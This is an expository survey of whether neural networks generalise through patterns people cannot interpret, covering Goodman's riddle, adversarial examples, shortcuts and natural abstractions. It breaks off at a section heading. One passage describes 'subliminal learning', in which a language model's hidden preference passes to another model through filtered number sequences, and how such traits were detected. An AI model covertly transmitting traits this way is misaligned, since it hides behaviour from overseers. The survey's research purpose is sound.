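# Alien generalisation in neural networks: whether models succeed through patterns people cannot interpret

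## What generalisation is and how it can differ from ours

In machine learning, a model generalises when it is right about cases that were not in its training data. For example, a neural network trained on labelled photographs generalises when it correctly labels a new one. Alien generalisation is when the mechanism, meaning the computation inside the network that produces the behaviour, does not match the concepts or procedures people would use for the task. The phrase is not an established technical term, and the several authors who call networks "alien" do not all mean the same thing.

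### Training and testing

A neural network processes numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear rule (often replacing every negative number with zero) and passes the outcome to the next layer. The units that hold these intermediate numbers are called neurons. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on examples with known answers, measuring the error, shifting the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeating this many times. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Mechanistic interpretability, the field they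 review, is the attempt to reverse-engineer those mechanisms.

A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so low error on them proves little. Researchers therefore hold some examples back as test data and measure the error there. As Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, training error systematically understates the error to expect on new cases, whereas an independent test set gives an unbiased estimate. They cite Li and Flanigan's finding that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on every benchmark released before it and much worse on later ones. They attribute the gap to test questions leaking into the training data, which would mean the earlier benchmarks were not independent tests.

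Even a clean test set normally comes from the same source as the training set, so two rules that agree on everything that source produces will get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere.

### Why the data never fix the rule

Suppose the training data are three points, (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), and the task is to predict y from x. The rule y = x fits all three exactly. So does

y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3),

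because the added product is zero whenever x is 1, 2 or 3. At x = 4 the product is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, so the straight line predicts 4 and the cubic predicts 10. Nothing in the three points favours either answer.

The cubic is one of infinitely many that fit the three points. For any nonzero constant c, y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) passes through all three and predicts 4 + 6c at x = 4, which can be any number except 4. More data don't remove the problem. A fourth point at (4,4) rules out all of these cubics, but y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) fits all four points and predicts 5 + 24c at x = 5.

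Photographs raise the same problem. If most pictures of fish in a training set show an angler holding the fish, a model can fit the labels about equally well by detecting fish or by detecting fingers gripping something. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Brendel and Bethge in which image models identified fish by the fingers. Testing the models on similar pictures would not have revealed this.

### Goodman's riddle

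The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the point its best-known form in 1955, under the name "the new riddle of induction". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry illustrates it with a gemologist's notebook, in which every emerald examined before some time t is green. A new word, "grue", applies to things examined before t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald in the notebook is therefore grue as well as green, and the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined after t will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue.

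Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" does not make the word illegitimate, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. He introduced a partner word, "bleen", which means blue if examined before t and otherwise green. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen".

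Advice to pick the simplest rule has the same problem. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) reports Goodman's reply that what counts as simple depends on the language. In the grue speaker's language, "all emeralds are grue" is the short hypothesis. Likewise, if we define g(x) as x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), we can write the cubic as y = g(x), which is about as short as y = x. Aaronson is not very troubled by this. He writes that if people define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world", they should not be surprised when their predictions go wrong. That seems sensible, but it assumes that the world has a grain and that ordinary human concepts follow it.

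Goodman's own solution was that people prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it in many more past predictions. W. V. Quine later offered a reason to trust such habits: evolution shaped human perception to pick out properties that helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, notes a gap in this argument that is important for neural networks. The argument gives some reason to rely on the properties that strike people as natural, but no reason to think that other properties could not predict just as well.

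### Inductive bias

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. For example, two learners can both fit the three points exactly but give different answers at x = 4. One that always takes the polynomial of lowest degree will answer 4, while a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answer from the closest known example, will answer 3.

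A learner needs some bias, because without one it would have no grounds for any answer. But no bias is best everywhere. Ilievski and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all statistical learners without prior knowledge generalise equally well on average over every possible distribution of data. A bias that helps on some distributions hurts as much on others. Learning works in practice because the biases in use suit the actual world.

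People get their inductive biases from evolution and experience, while a network gets its bias from its architecture and training procedure. Researchers can usually describe a network's bias only roughly. One such description is "simplicity bias", the tendency to settle on an easy cue and ignore the rest. Ilievski and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates oranges from avocados by colour alone, though other features would have worked equally well. Whether a network generalises in an alien way therefore depends largely on whether its inductive bias leads it to the same rule a person would have picked.

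### Two meanings of "generalisation"

Psychologists and machine-learning researchers can misunderstand each other because they use the word "generalisation" differently. Ilievski and colleagues distinguish three meanings. Generalisation can be the process of forming concepts or rules from examples, the product of that process (such as a category, a rule or a trained model), or an operator, meaning the product applied to new data. In machine learning, which focuses on the operator, a model generalises if its predictions on new data are accurate.

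Cognitive scientists describe the process of generalisation in more detail. Ilievski and colleagues use French's division of it into abstraction (forming a schema from instances), extension (applying the schema to further situations) and analogy (adapting it to a new context). Human categories also depend on context. They describe a study by Labov in which people might call the same vessel a cup, a bowl or a vase, depending on whether the setting suggested soup or flowers. The mathematical theories of machine generalisation deal mostly with abstraction, and mostly with the case where training and test data come from the same distribution. There are no general guarantees when the distributions differ.

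The paper argues that people and machines use different processes and so arrive at different products. People tend to form sparse concepts that they can combine and apply in new domains, often with a causal explanation, while statistical learners arrive at patterns and probability distributions. The paper's 2024 list of things such learners cannot do has dated quickly, but its distinction between process, product and operator has held up.

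They argue that for people and AI systems to work together, a model's output only needs to line up with human concepts, whatever process produces it. That is reasonable for the cases someone has checked. But the straight line and the cubic also agree on every checked case, and predicting the value at x = 4 requires knowing which of the two rules is in use.

### The parts inside a network

Finding that out requires looking inside the network, which researchers describe in terms of features and circuits. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents and uses, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. A *circuit* is a set of connected network parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that detects cars from windows at the top of a region and wheels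 at the bottom. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) argue that the definition of a feature should not require that people can put it into words, because that would rule out alien features before anyone had looked for them.

The state of a layer is a list of numbers, one for each neuron, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A *basis* is a set of directions used as axes to describe that point. The neurons provide one basis, but there are others, and a mechanism that looks complicated in the neuron basis can look simple in a well-chosen one.

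A *polysemantic neuron* is one that appears to respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked for a shared feature and found none. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), polysemantic neurons can arise even when training has not failed, because the directions in which a network learns to represent features need not match the axes set by its architecture.

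*Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with three colours in two dimensions. Each colour is represented by an arrow of length 1, and the three arrows point out from a shared centre, 120 degrees apart. Measuring along the red arrow gives 1 when only red is present and −½ when only green or only blue is, and a rule that replaces negative numbers with zero removes the false reading. When red and green are both present, each measures ½ instead of 1, so the scheme works best when few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), but warned that it was unclear which findings carried over to real networks. Researchers still dispute this.

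### Three senses of "alien"

Bereska and Gavves use the phrase "alien representational patterns" when they discuss image changes too faint for people to see. Sharkey and colleagues write of "potentially alien cognition" after a list that ranges from protein structures to simple arithmetic. The two phrases describe different kinds of strangeness, and three kinds need separate names.

An *unnoticed pattern* is a regularity in the data that the network uses but people do not perceive. For example, a network might tell cats from dogs in photographs partly by a pixel texture too faint for people to see. Some researchers use such patterns to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network gets wrong after changes so small that people often don't notice them.

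In an *unfamiliar procedure*, the network does a familiar task by a method people would not choose. The standard example is modular addition, which works like a clock face, so 9 + 5 makes 2. A person would add 9 and 5, then subtract 12. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network, studied by Neel Nanda and colleagues, that learned to do such sums with a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves.

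*No short description* means that nothing brief enough for a person to hold in mind captures what the network does. Protein folding may be an example. Networks predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, which people cannot do unaided. Buckner recalls that philosophers of science long doubted whether anyone could reduce folding to general principles, because the interactions within the chain are so numerous and complex. A short description could still exist, even though nobody has found one.

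A pattern can fit one of these senses without fitting the others. Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of a small region and smooth, blurry texture on the other. Nobody on the team had expected such a feature, but it turned out to be a simple and sensible way to find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. People can see this pattern once someone points it out, so whether it counts as "unnoticed" depends partly on when one asks. The clock-arithmetic network has nothing hidden in its data, and researchers came to understand its method well, but people would not use that method themselves. One can also imagine a network that weighs ten thousand ordinary cues, each of which a person could name, in a combination that nobody could summarise.

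Treating the different senses as one leads to bad arguments. For example, the decoding of the clock-arithmetic network is evidence that people can understand unfamiliar procedures. But it doesn't show whether image classifiers rely on textures that people cannot see, and it is weak evidence about whether a network with billions of weights has a short description.

### Four views

The literature contains four views of how networks generalise, and some people hold more than one. The first is that networks succeed partly by using real patterns that people do not notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued for this in 2019 from experiments on adversarial examples. Buckner takes the view seriously as philosophy, but allows that some of the patterns may be artefacts of deep learning. The second view is that networks that generalise well come to share human concepts. Its best-known form is John Wentworth's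 natural abstraction hypothesis, that many different learners arrive at the same summaries of the world. Olah and colleagues made a related conjecture that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

The third view is that researchers can decode a mechanism even when it is thoroughly unfamiliar. A natural example is the work of Nanda and colleagues on modular addition and on grokking, a network's late jump from memorising its training examples to generalising. Defenders of the fourth view think that much of what networks learn has no short description, so in many cases there is no compact mechanism to decode. The neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording have argued along these lines, as has Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety.

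## First view: networks use real patterns people do not notice

Researchers once expected networks that do well at human tasks to follow rules and abstractions like people's. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes how adversarial examples upset this expectation. For almost any photograph that a network classifies correctly, an attacker can find a change that people don't notice but that changes the network's answer. For example, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added faint noise to a picture of a panda, and the network classified it as a gibbon. Random noise has to be very strong to have this effect, so an attacker instead calculates how each pixel affects the network's error, much as training does for each weight, and slightly changes all the pixels at once to increase the error. Attacks also work outside vision, even against Go programs stronger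 than any human player.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial examples arise because networks learn faint patterns in ordinary photographs that do predict the label. Training for accuracy alone does not stop a network from using these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change to the image. A tail or a pair of ears, they write, is "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". Most early explanations had instead treated adversarial examples as aberrations, caused by overfitting or by the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

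### Useful features and robustly useful features

Their definitions use two classes, such as cat and dog, written as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that over the whole data set it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For some ρ greater than 0, a feature is *ρ-useful* if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E means the average over the data. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature's sign matches the label, so a useful feature is one that goes along with the label on average. For some γ greater than 0, a useful feature is *γ-robustly useful* if

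E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

where δ ranges over the changes an attacker may make to the image, normally ones too small for people to notice. The attacker picks the worst δ for each image separately. A *useful, non-robust feature* satisfies the first formula but not the second.

For example, suppose f is +1 or −1 and matches the label on 90% of images. Its average product is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If tiny pixel changes can shift f by at most 0.1, the worst-case average is 0.7 and the feature is robust. If the same changes can shift f by 2, the worst-case average is −1.2 and the feature points to the wrong class. A faint texture is vulnerable in this way because it may be no stronger than the change the attacker can make.

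Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls this definition vacuous because it implies that every data set has non-robust features. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data and differs only on inputs the data never contain, much as the cubic agrees with the straight line at three points. Ilyas and colleagues admit that their formulas include some features they did not intend, and say their experiments support a stronger claim than the formulas express. The case for the first view therefore depends on the experiments.

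### Training on labels that look wrong

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

1. The researchers trained a network on the ordinary training set. It scored 95.3% on the test set.
2. They gave every training image a target class by a fixed rule, for instance the next class on the list. Under that rule the target for every bird is "cat" and the target for every cat is "deer".
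3. They changed each image slightly, until the network assigned it to the target class.
4. They stored the changed image with the target class as its label. To a person the new training set looks simply mislabelled, with normal pictures of birds under the label "cat".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on this set alone, and tested it on the ordinary test set with unaltered pictures and correct labels.

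A network that learned only what people can see in the new training set would label real birds "cat" and real cats "deer", and would score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for random guessing. It often labelled real cats "cat", even though the visible features in its training set pointed to "deer" and only the faint pattern pointed to "cat".

In another version, the researchers chose the target classes at random, so the visible content of an image was almost unrelated to its label. They also repeated both versions on a reduced form of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

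| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test set | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the changes had only exploited quirks of the first network, a second network could not have learned anything about unaltered photographs from them. The result also explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since two networks trained on similar data will pick up similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues checked this with five network designs, and those that learned more from the mislabelled-looking images were also fooled more often by the first network's adversarial examples.

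They conclude that as long as networks rely on such features, nobody can expect explanations that are "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". A heat map that highlights only a cat's ears makes sense to people but leaves out part of what the network used. A complete heat map would also include what looks like noise. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) similarly accuse research on explainable AI of fitting its explanations to human intuition at the expense of faithfulness.

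This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The experiment is strong evidence for patterns that people don't see when they look at the pictures. Somebody who studied those patterns with other tools might still be able to describe them, for example as a regularity in the fine detail, so the result doesn't show that the network has no short description.

### Bugs, leaks and copies

In one of the comments on the paper that the online journal *Distill* published in August 2019, Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples are bugs. His attack pushed one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten similar networks on the right one. It fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. He then repeated the mislabelled-image experiment with these examples. The new network scored 2.5% on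 the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted labels, so it had learned only the visible content.

In another of his experiments, there was no faint pattern to find, and the network's weakness came from memorising wrong labels. Each image was all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple rule for this task still gives the same answer after very large changes to an image. He trained a network until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones. Its answer on almost all test images then flipped after a change about ninety times smaller than the simple rule could withstand.

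Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the bugs would not make the problem go away. They also thought Nakkiran's result supported their claim, because the examples that did not transfer to other networks were the same ones that taught a new network nothing. This seems right, though the title of their original paper suggested that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

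Another comment was that, in the version with random labels, the attack might have added faint traces of ordinary, visible features, and the second network might have learned from those. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such traces could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-rule version to deal with this problem. In that version the visible features go with the wrong label, so relying on them lowers the score. Its 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% from the version with random labels.

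Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the second network was in effect copying the first. Researchers call this distillation, and it can work even when the data look meaningless, because the labels carry information about the network that produced them. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works between different network designs, so the second network could only be copying features, not weights. If those features were useless on real photographs, the copy would have been useless too.

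### Are the patterns really so strange?

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, accepted that networks use non-robust features but questioned how foreign those features are to people. Some might be statistical accidents of the data set, unrelated to the animal in the picture. Others might look like noise in isolation but be small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

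To tell these apart, they first made a network robust through adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples with their correct labels to stop the network relying on fragile patterns. They then built test images in which only the robust network's features predicted the label, and used them to test networks that had learned from mislabelled-looking pictures. If non-robust features had nothing to do with visible ones, the networks trained with the fixed rule should have scored below chance. Those networks scored between 22% and 25% on the reduced ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%, and mostly between 11% and 14% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. The CIFAR-10 margin is small, but the ImageNet result is hard to explain unless some of the faint patterns belong to the same objects that people see.

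Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this view more severely. They argued that a real feature of the world should help with more than one kind of learning. Their four tasks were ordinary classification, matching two altered copies of a picture, filling in missing patches and removing added noise. For each task they trained one network on images that carried only non-robust features and another on images that carried only robust ones, then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned. They expressed each score as a share of the score from ordinary images. In the worst of the four tasks, robust features reached 0.791 on CIFAR-10 and non-robust features only 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied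 to one way of learning.

Their test is hard to pass, however. A network that fills in missing patches gets most of its score from large shapes and colours, so it might ignore a faint pattern that really does distinguish cats from dogs. The low scores show that the patterns have narrow uses, but the patterns may still be real.

People may also be able to guess how networks misread some adversarial images. In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people images that had fooled networks and asked them to guess the network's answer from a short list. People picked the right answer more often than chance in eight experiments on five sets of images, including some that earlier researchers had called totally unrecognisable. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) later found that the agreement between people and networks was weaker and more variable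 than this, and depended heavily on which images and alternative answers people saw. The experiments undermine the idea that people can never guess a network's errors, but they provide little evidence about changes too faint to see, because the images were mostly nonsense patterns or pictures with visible changes.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly accepts that the "bug" and "feature" explanations can both be right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the mislabelled-image experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. They then measured how common each kind of adversarial example is. For each network under attack, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting weights. If an altered image also changes the other four networks' answers, the attack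 has probably changed a pattern in the data that all five use, whereas if their answers barely change, the attack has found a flaw specific to one network.

The share of blind spots fell as attacks grew stronger. When the attack could change each pixel's brightness by at most 1/255 of the full range, about 64% of the successful examples were blind spots by the loosest threshold. The share was about 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Blind spots were also fragile. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes restored the original answer for about 86% of examples built to fool only one network, but for under 5% of standard ones. The measure assumes that networks with different starting weights find the same features, so a real pattern found by only one of them would count as a bug.

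The two weaknesses also respond to different training methods. Steering a network towards weights that can change slightly with little effect cut the share of blind spots at 1/255 from about 64% to 28%, but did not make the features themselves harder to reverse. Adversarial training raised the average change needed to reverse them about fourfold.

Crawford and colleagues also answer part of the criticism by Li and colleagues. In a companion experiment, Ilyas's team had made a training set restricted to robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. Li and colleagues found that little of this robustness survived stronger attacks, and doubted that real data sets contain robust features at all. Crawford and colleagues see the same drop. Under perturbations of up to 8/255, such a network keeps 2.0% accuracy, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They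 attribute the drop to the return of non-robust features, because a network can build the visible features in the new images out of fragile parts. This fits the entanglement that Springer and colleagues found.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the weakness to superposition, the overlapping storage of many features in fewer neurons. Superposition would make a network fragile because small changes to many unrelated features can add up. Suppose the measurement of "cat" overlaps by 0.01 with each of 1,000 unrelated features. An attacker who shifts each of those features by only 0.1 moves the "cat" measurement by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, which may be enough to change the answer. The attack would not need to change any pattern that predicts cats. This may well explain some adversarial examples, but a full explanation must also show why a second network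 can learn about real cats from adversarial examples.

There is no longer serious doubt that ordinary image sets contain useful non-robust features, but it is still unclear whether they are worth relying on.

### Shortcuts and patterns that last

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in data from one source but fails when conditions change. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives the example of a network that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Snow is easy to see, and no tiny change to the pixels will remove it, so it is technically a robust feature, but it is a bad way to recognise a wolf. A pattern that an attacker can easily destroy can still predict the label in every hospital or country where nobody is attacking. Surviving tampering is therefore separate from surviving a change of conditions, and the mislabelled-image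 experiment is evidence only about tampering.

Texture bias shows how hard it can be to classify a cue. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly went by the shape, while standard image networks trained on ImageNet mostly went by the texture and answered "elephant". Training on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless, made a network rely more on shape. Texture is a reliable cue in ordinary photographs, so a normal test set would not reveal that a network relies on it rather than on shape. Such a network uses a real property of elephants but gives it far more weight than people do.

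Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-label experiment on five sets of small medical images. A network trained only on non-robust features scored 59% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. They also tested whether these features stay useful under changes such as blur, noise and altered contrast, by comparing standard networks with adversarially trained ones before and after the changes.

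| Image set and type of training | Accuracy on normal test images | Average accuracy on degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, standard | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides, adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, standard | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Non-robust features helped when the images were unchanged, but on most of the datasets they did harm once the images changed. The pneumonia X-rays were the exception, because the network trained only on non-robust features still did well on degraded images. Non-robust features can therefore remain useful after images change. However, the images were only 32 pixels on a side and the researchers produced the changes artificially. Data from a different hospital would be a better test.

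Faint patterns can mislead a network even when nobody has altered the picture. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard and an adversarially trained network on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs. Only the standard network was right on 5,002 of them (10.0%), and only the adversarially trained one was right on 2,140 (4.3%). The researchers attribute the standard network's errors on those 2,140 images to fine patterns that point to the wrong class. When they filtered out the finest detail, the standard network got 31.8% of these images right.

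Almost any disturbance would produce some of that recovery, because the set contains only images the network got wrong, and any two networks will disagree about some images. In a more informative experiment, the researchers moved the fine detail from a misclassified image onto a correctly classified one, and the wrong answer carried over only 0.17% of the time. These misleading patterns, at least, work only in combination with the image they came from, and do not indicate a class such as "cat" wherever they appear.

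The best-known example of an unnoticed pattern outside adversarial research is from radiology. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that networks could identify a patient's self-reported race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, including on images from sources not used in training. Radiologists have no known way to do this. Body mass index and differences in disease did not explain the result, and the networks still succeeded on images filtered so heavily that people could not recognise them as X-rays.

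In 2024 William Lotter showed that the way hospitals take and process the images, including the contrast settings and how much of the body is in view, influenced the networks' predictions of race. This part of the cue looks like a shortcut, since it reflects clinical practice and a hospital could change it. Lotter expected other factors to contribute as well. A pattern that people do not notice may therefore not be about the patient's body.

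### Artefacts or non-human concepts

Buckner uses the idea of an artefact to interpret these results. A lens flare in a photograph is a predictable product of bright light and the camera's optics. It can help someone work out where the sun was, but it is not an object in the scene. Some of the features that networks find may likewise be artefacts of deep learning, while others may be real properties of the world that only an "alien" perception can pick up. High accuracy does not show which kind a feature is, because artefacts can also be useful for prediction. Buckner therefore asks for a theory of the artefacts that deep learning produces, like those scientists have for the artefacts of older instruments.

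One way to test whether a pattern is real is to change the network design or the kind of learning and see whether the pattern is still there. The evidence is mixed. Non-robust features carry over from one network design to another, which is evidence that they are not a quirk of one design. But they carry over poorly from classification to other kinds of learning, which suggests that classification itself helps produce them.

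Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. A network that separates sweaters from shoes could use features that define the classes (overall shape), likely cues that people also use (shoelaces), likely cues that people don't use (a typical sweater texture), or accidents of the data set (a background colour). He thinks networks use all of these. Researchers routinely reuse parts of a trained network for a new task, which he takes as evidence that networks don't rely only on accidents, because reuse would fail if the features held only in the original data. He speculates that for pure prediction there are probably many more useful non-human concepts than human ones.

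By this definition, a concept stops being non-human as soon as one researcher learns to use it and explain it to others. Like "unnoticed", "non-human" then describes what people know at a given time and leaves open whether anyone could learn the concept. Freiesleben and König doubt that people will ever understand the concepts of machine-learning models. They also give a reason to expect human and model concepts to differ, which is that people need shared concepts to communicate and to handle many different tasks, while a classifier can be trained without doing either. This argument is weaker for language models, which learn from text that people wrote to communicate with each other.

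Freiesleben also argues that even if some texture on the panda really is typical of gibbons, the animal's shape should outweigh it. The network's main mistake may be that it does not weigh features by their importance, rather than that it uses a strange one. The debate about bugs and features tends to miss this point.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case of a language model learning from a hidden pattern in text. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences so that only numbers remained, then trained a "student" model on them. The student named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before the training. They call this subliminal learning.

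The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, whereas in the image experiments a network of another design could still learn. The numbers need not contain anything that means "owl" in general. They carry traces of the teacher's weights, and a student that starts from the same base model shifts in the same direction as the teacher when it learns to imitate them. A person who studied the numbers alone might find nothing, because the pattern affects only a closely related network.

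The trait can be easier to find inside the student than in the data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined a model that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences. They ran this model and the original on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and, for each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words), averaged the difference between the two models' internal numbers at a middle layer. When they translated this difference into words with a standard tool, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the ten highest-ranked results. When they added a magnified copy of the difference back into the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee". An AI agent given these results but not the training data worked out that the training had produced a preference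 for cats.

So a pattern people cannot read in the training data can leave a readable trace in the network. But the evidence is thin. Only one of the 33 models in the study had learned its trait subliminally, because no other openly available model showed a reliable preference of this kind. Minder and colleagues suspect the traces come from overfitting to very uniform training data. Mixing in ordinary text during training mostly removed them, so a trait learned from more varied data may be much harder to read.

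## Second view: networks that generalise well come to share our concepts

Networks can learn from patterns that people do not see, but they might still rely mainly on the concepts people use. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, gave a reason to expect this in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). His natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts:

1. *Abstractability.* For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself contains everything that matters far away from it. A gear has an enormous number of atoms, but someone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle of rotation.
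2. *Human compatibility.* These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
3. *Convergence.* A wide variety of learners find and use roughly the same summaries.

The argument needs abstractability, human compatibility and convergence. Without abstractability, there would be no short summaries to find. Without human compatibility, networks could all learn the same summaries and people could still find them strange. Without convergence, people could use the summaries while networks predicted just as well by other means.

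Wentworth believes in abstractability mainly because of chaos. Suppose someone knows the positions of many balls bouncing in a box almost exactly. Each collision magnifies the error, until nothing is predictable except what the collisions conserve, such as the total energy and the number of balls. He also points to the success of science. Billions of things could affect the speed of a sled on a slope, but controlling about a dozen is enough to get the same speed every time. The sled is a favourable example, though, because scientists made progress first on systems that a few variables could describe, while others, such as protein folding, resisted that approach for decades.

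### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one learner's concept must have a counterpart in another's. A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Suppose the observations come in separate parts, such as two distant chunks of the gas in a container. A latent is natural over those parts if it meets two conditions:

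- *Mediation.* For someone who knows the latent, looking at one part gives no further information about the other. Given the temperature of the gas, the exact motions of the particles in one chunk are no help in guessing the motions in the other.
- *Redundancy.* Each part alone is enough to work out the latent. Either chunk gives the same temperature.

A variable can meet one condition without the other. Any small patch of a bicycle's frame in a photograph reveals its colour, so the colour is redundant, but it does not mediate, because the patches also have other things in common, such as the lighting. The complete state of every particle in the gas would mediate, but it would not be redundant, because nobody could work it out from one chunk.

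The theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the two parts and whose latents both meet the mediation condition. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's. Bob's latent mediates between the two parts, so it must contain any information they share. That includes Alice's latent, because either part alone reveals it.

Natural latents are also the only latents with this guarantee. Bob could use the complete state of either part as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the parts. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each part alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

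Few real concepts meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two results nearly always match unless the coin is close to fair. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits about the first result, compared with 1 bit for a single flip of a fair coin. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits (2 × 0.058) about the result.

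The assumptions are strong. Alice and Bob must agree in their predictions and in how they divide the world into parts, their latents must explain all of the connection between those parts, and a natural latent must exist, which it often does not. The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound. If Bob's latent is the complete state of one chunk of gas, it determines the temperature, but his model need not contain anything that represents temperature. In the same sense, a network that merely stored every pixel of a photograph would determine the colour of the bicycle in it. Wentworth and Lorell also argue, plausibly but without proof, that a learner with limited room will tend to represent natural latents separately, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts.

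The theorem does not cover human compatibility. The contrast settings of an X-ray image affect every part of it, so they pass the redundancy test about as well as the bicycle's colour does. Networks can apparently use these settings to guess a patient's race, but radiologists do not. A pattern could therefore be close to a natural latent and still go unnoticed by people.

*Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's research programme, separates the claim that learners converge from his mathematical account of what they converge on. The claim could be true even if the account is wrong.

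### Universality and the Platonic representation hypothesis

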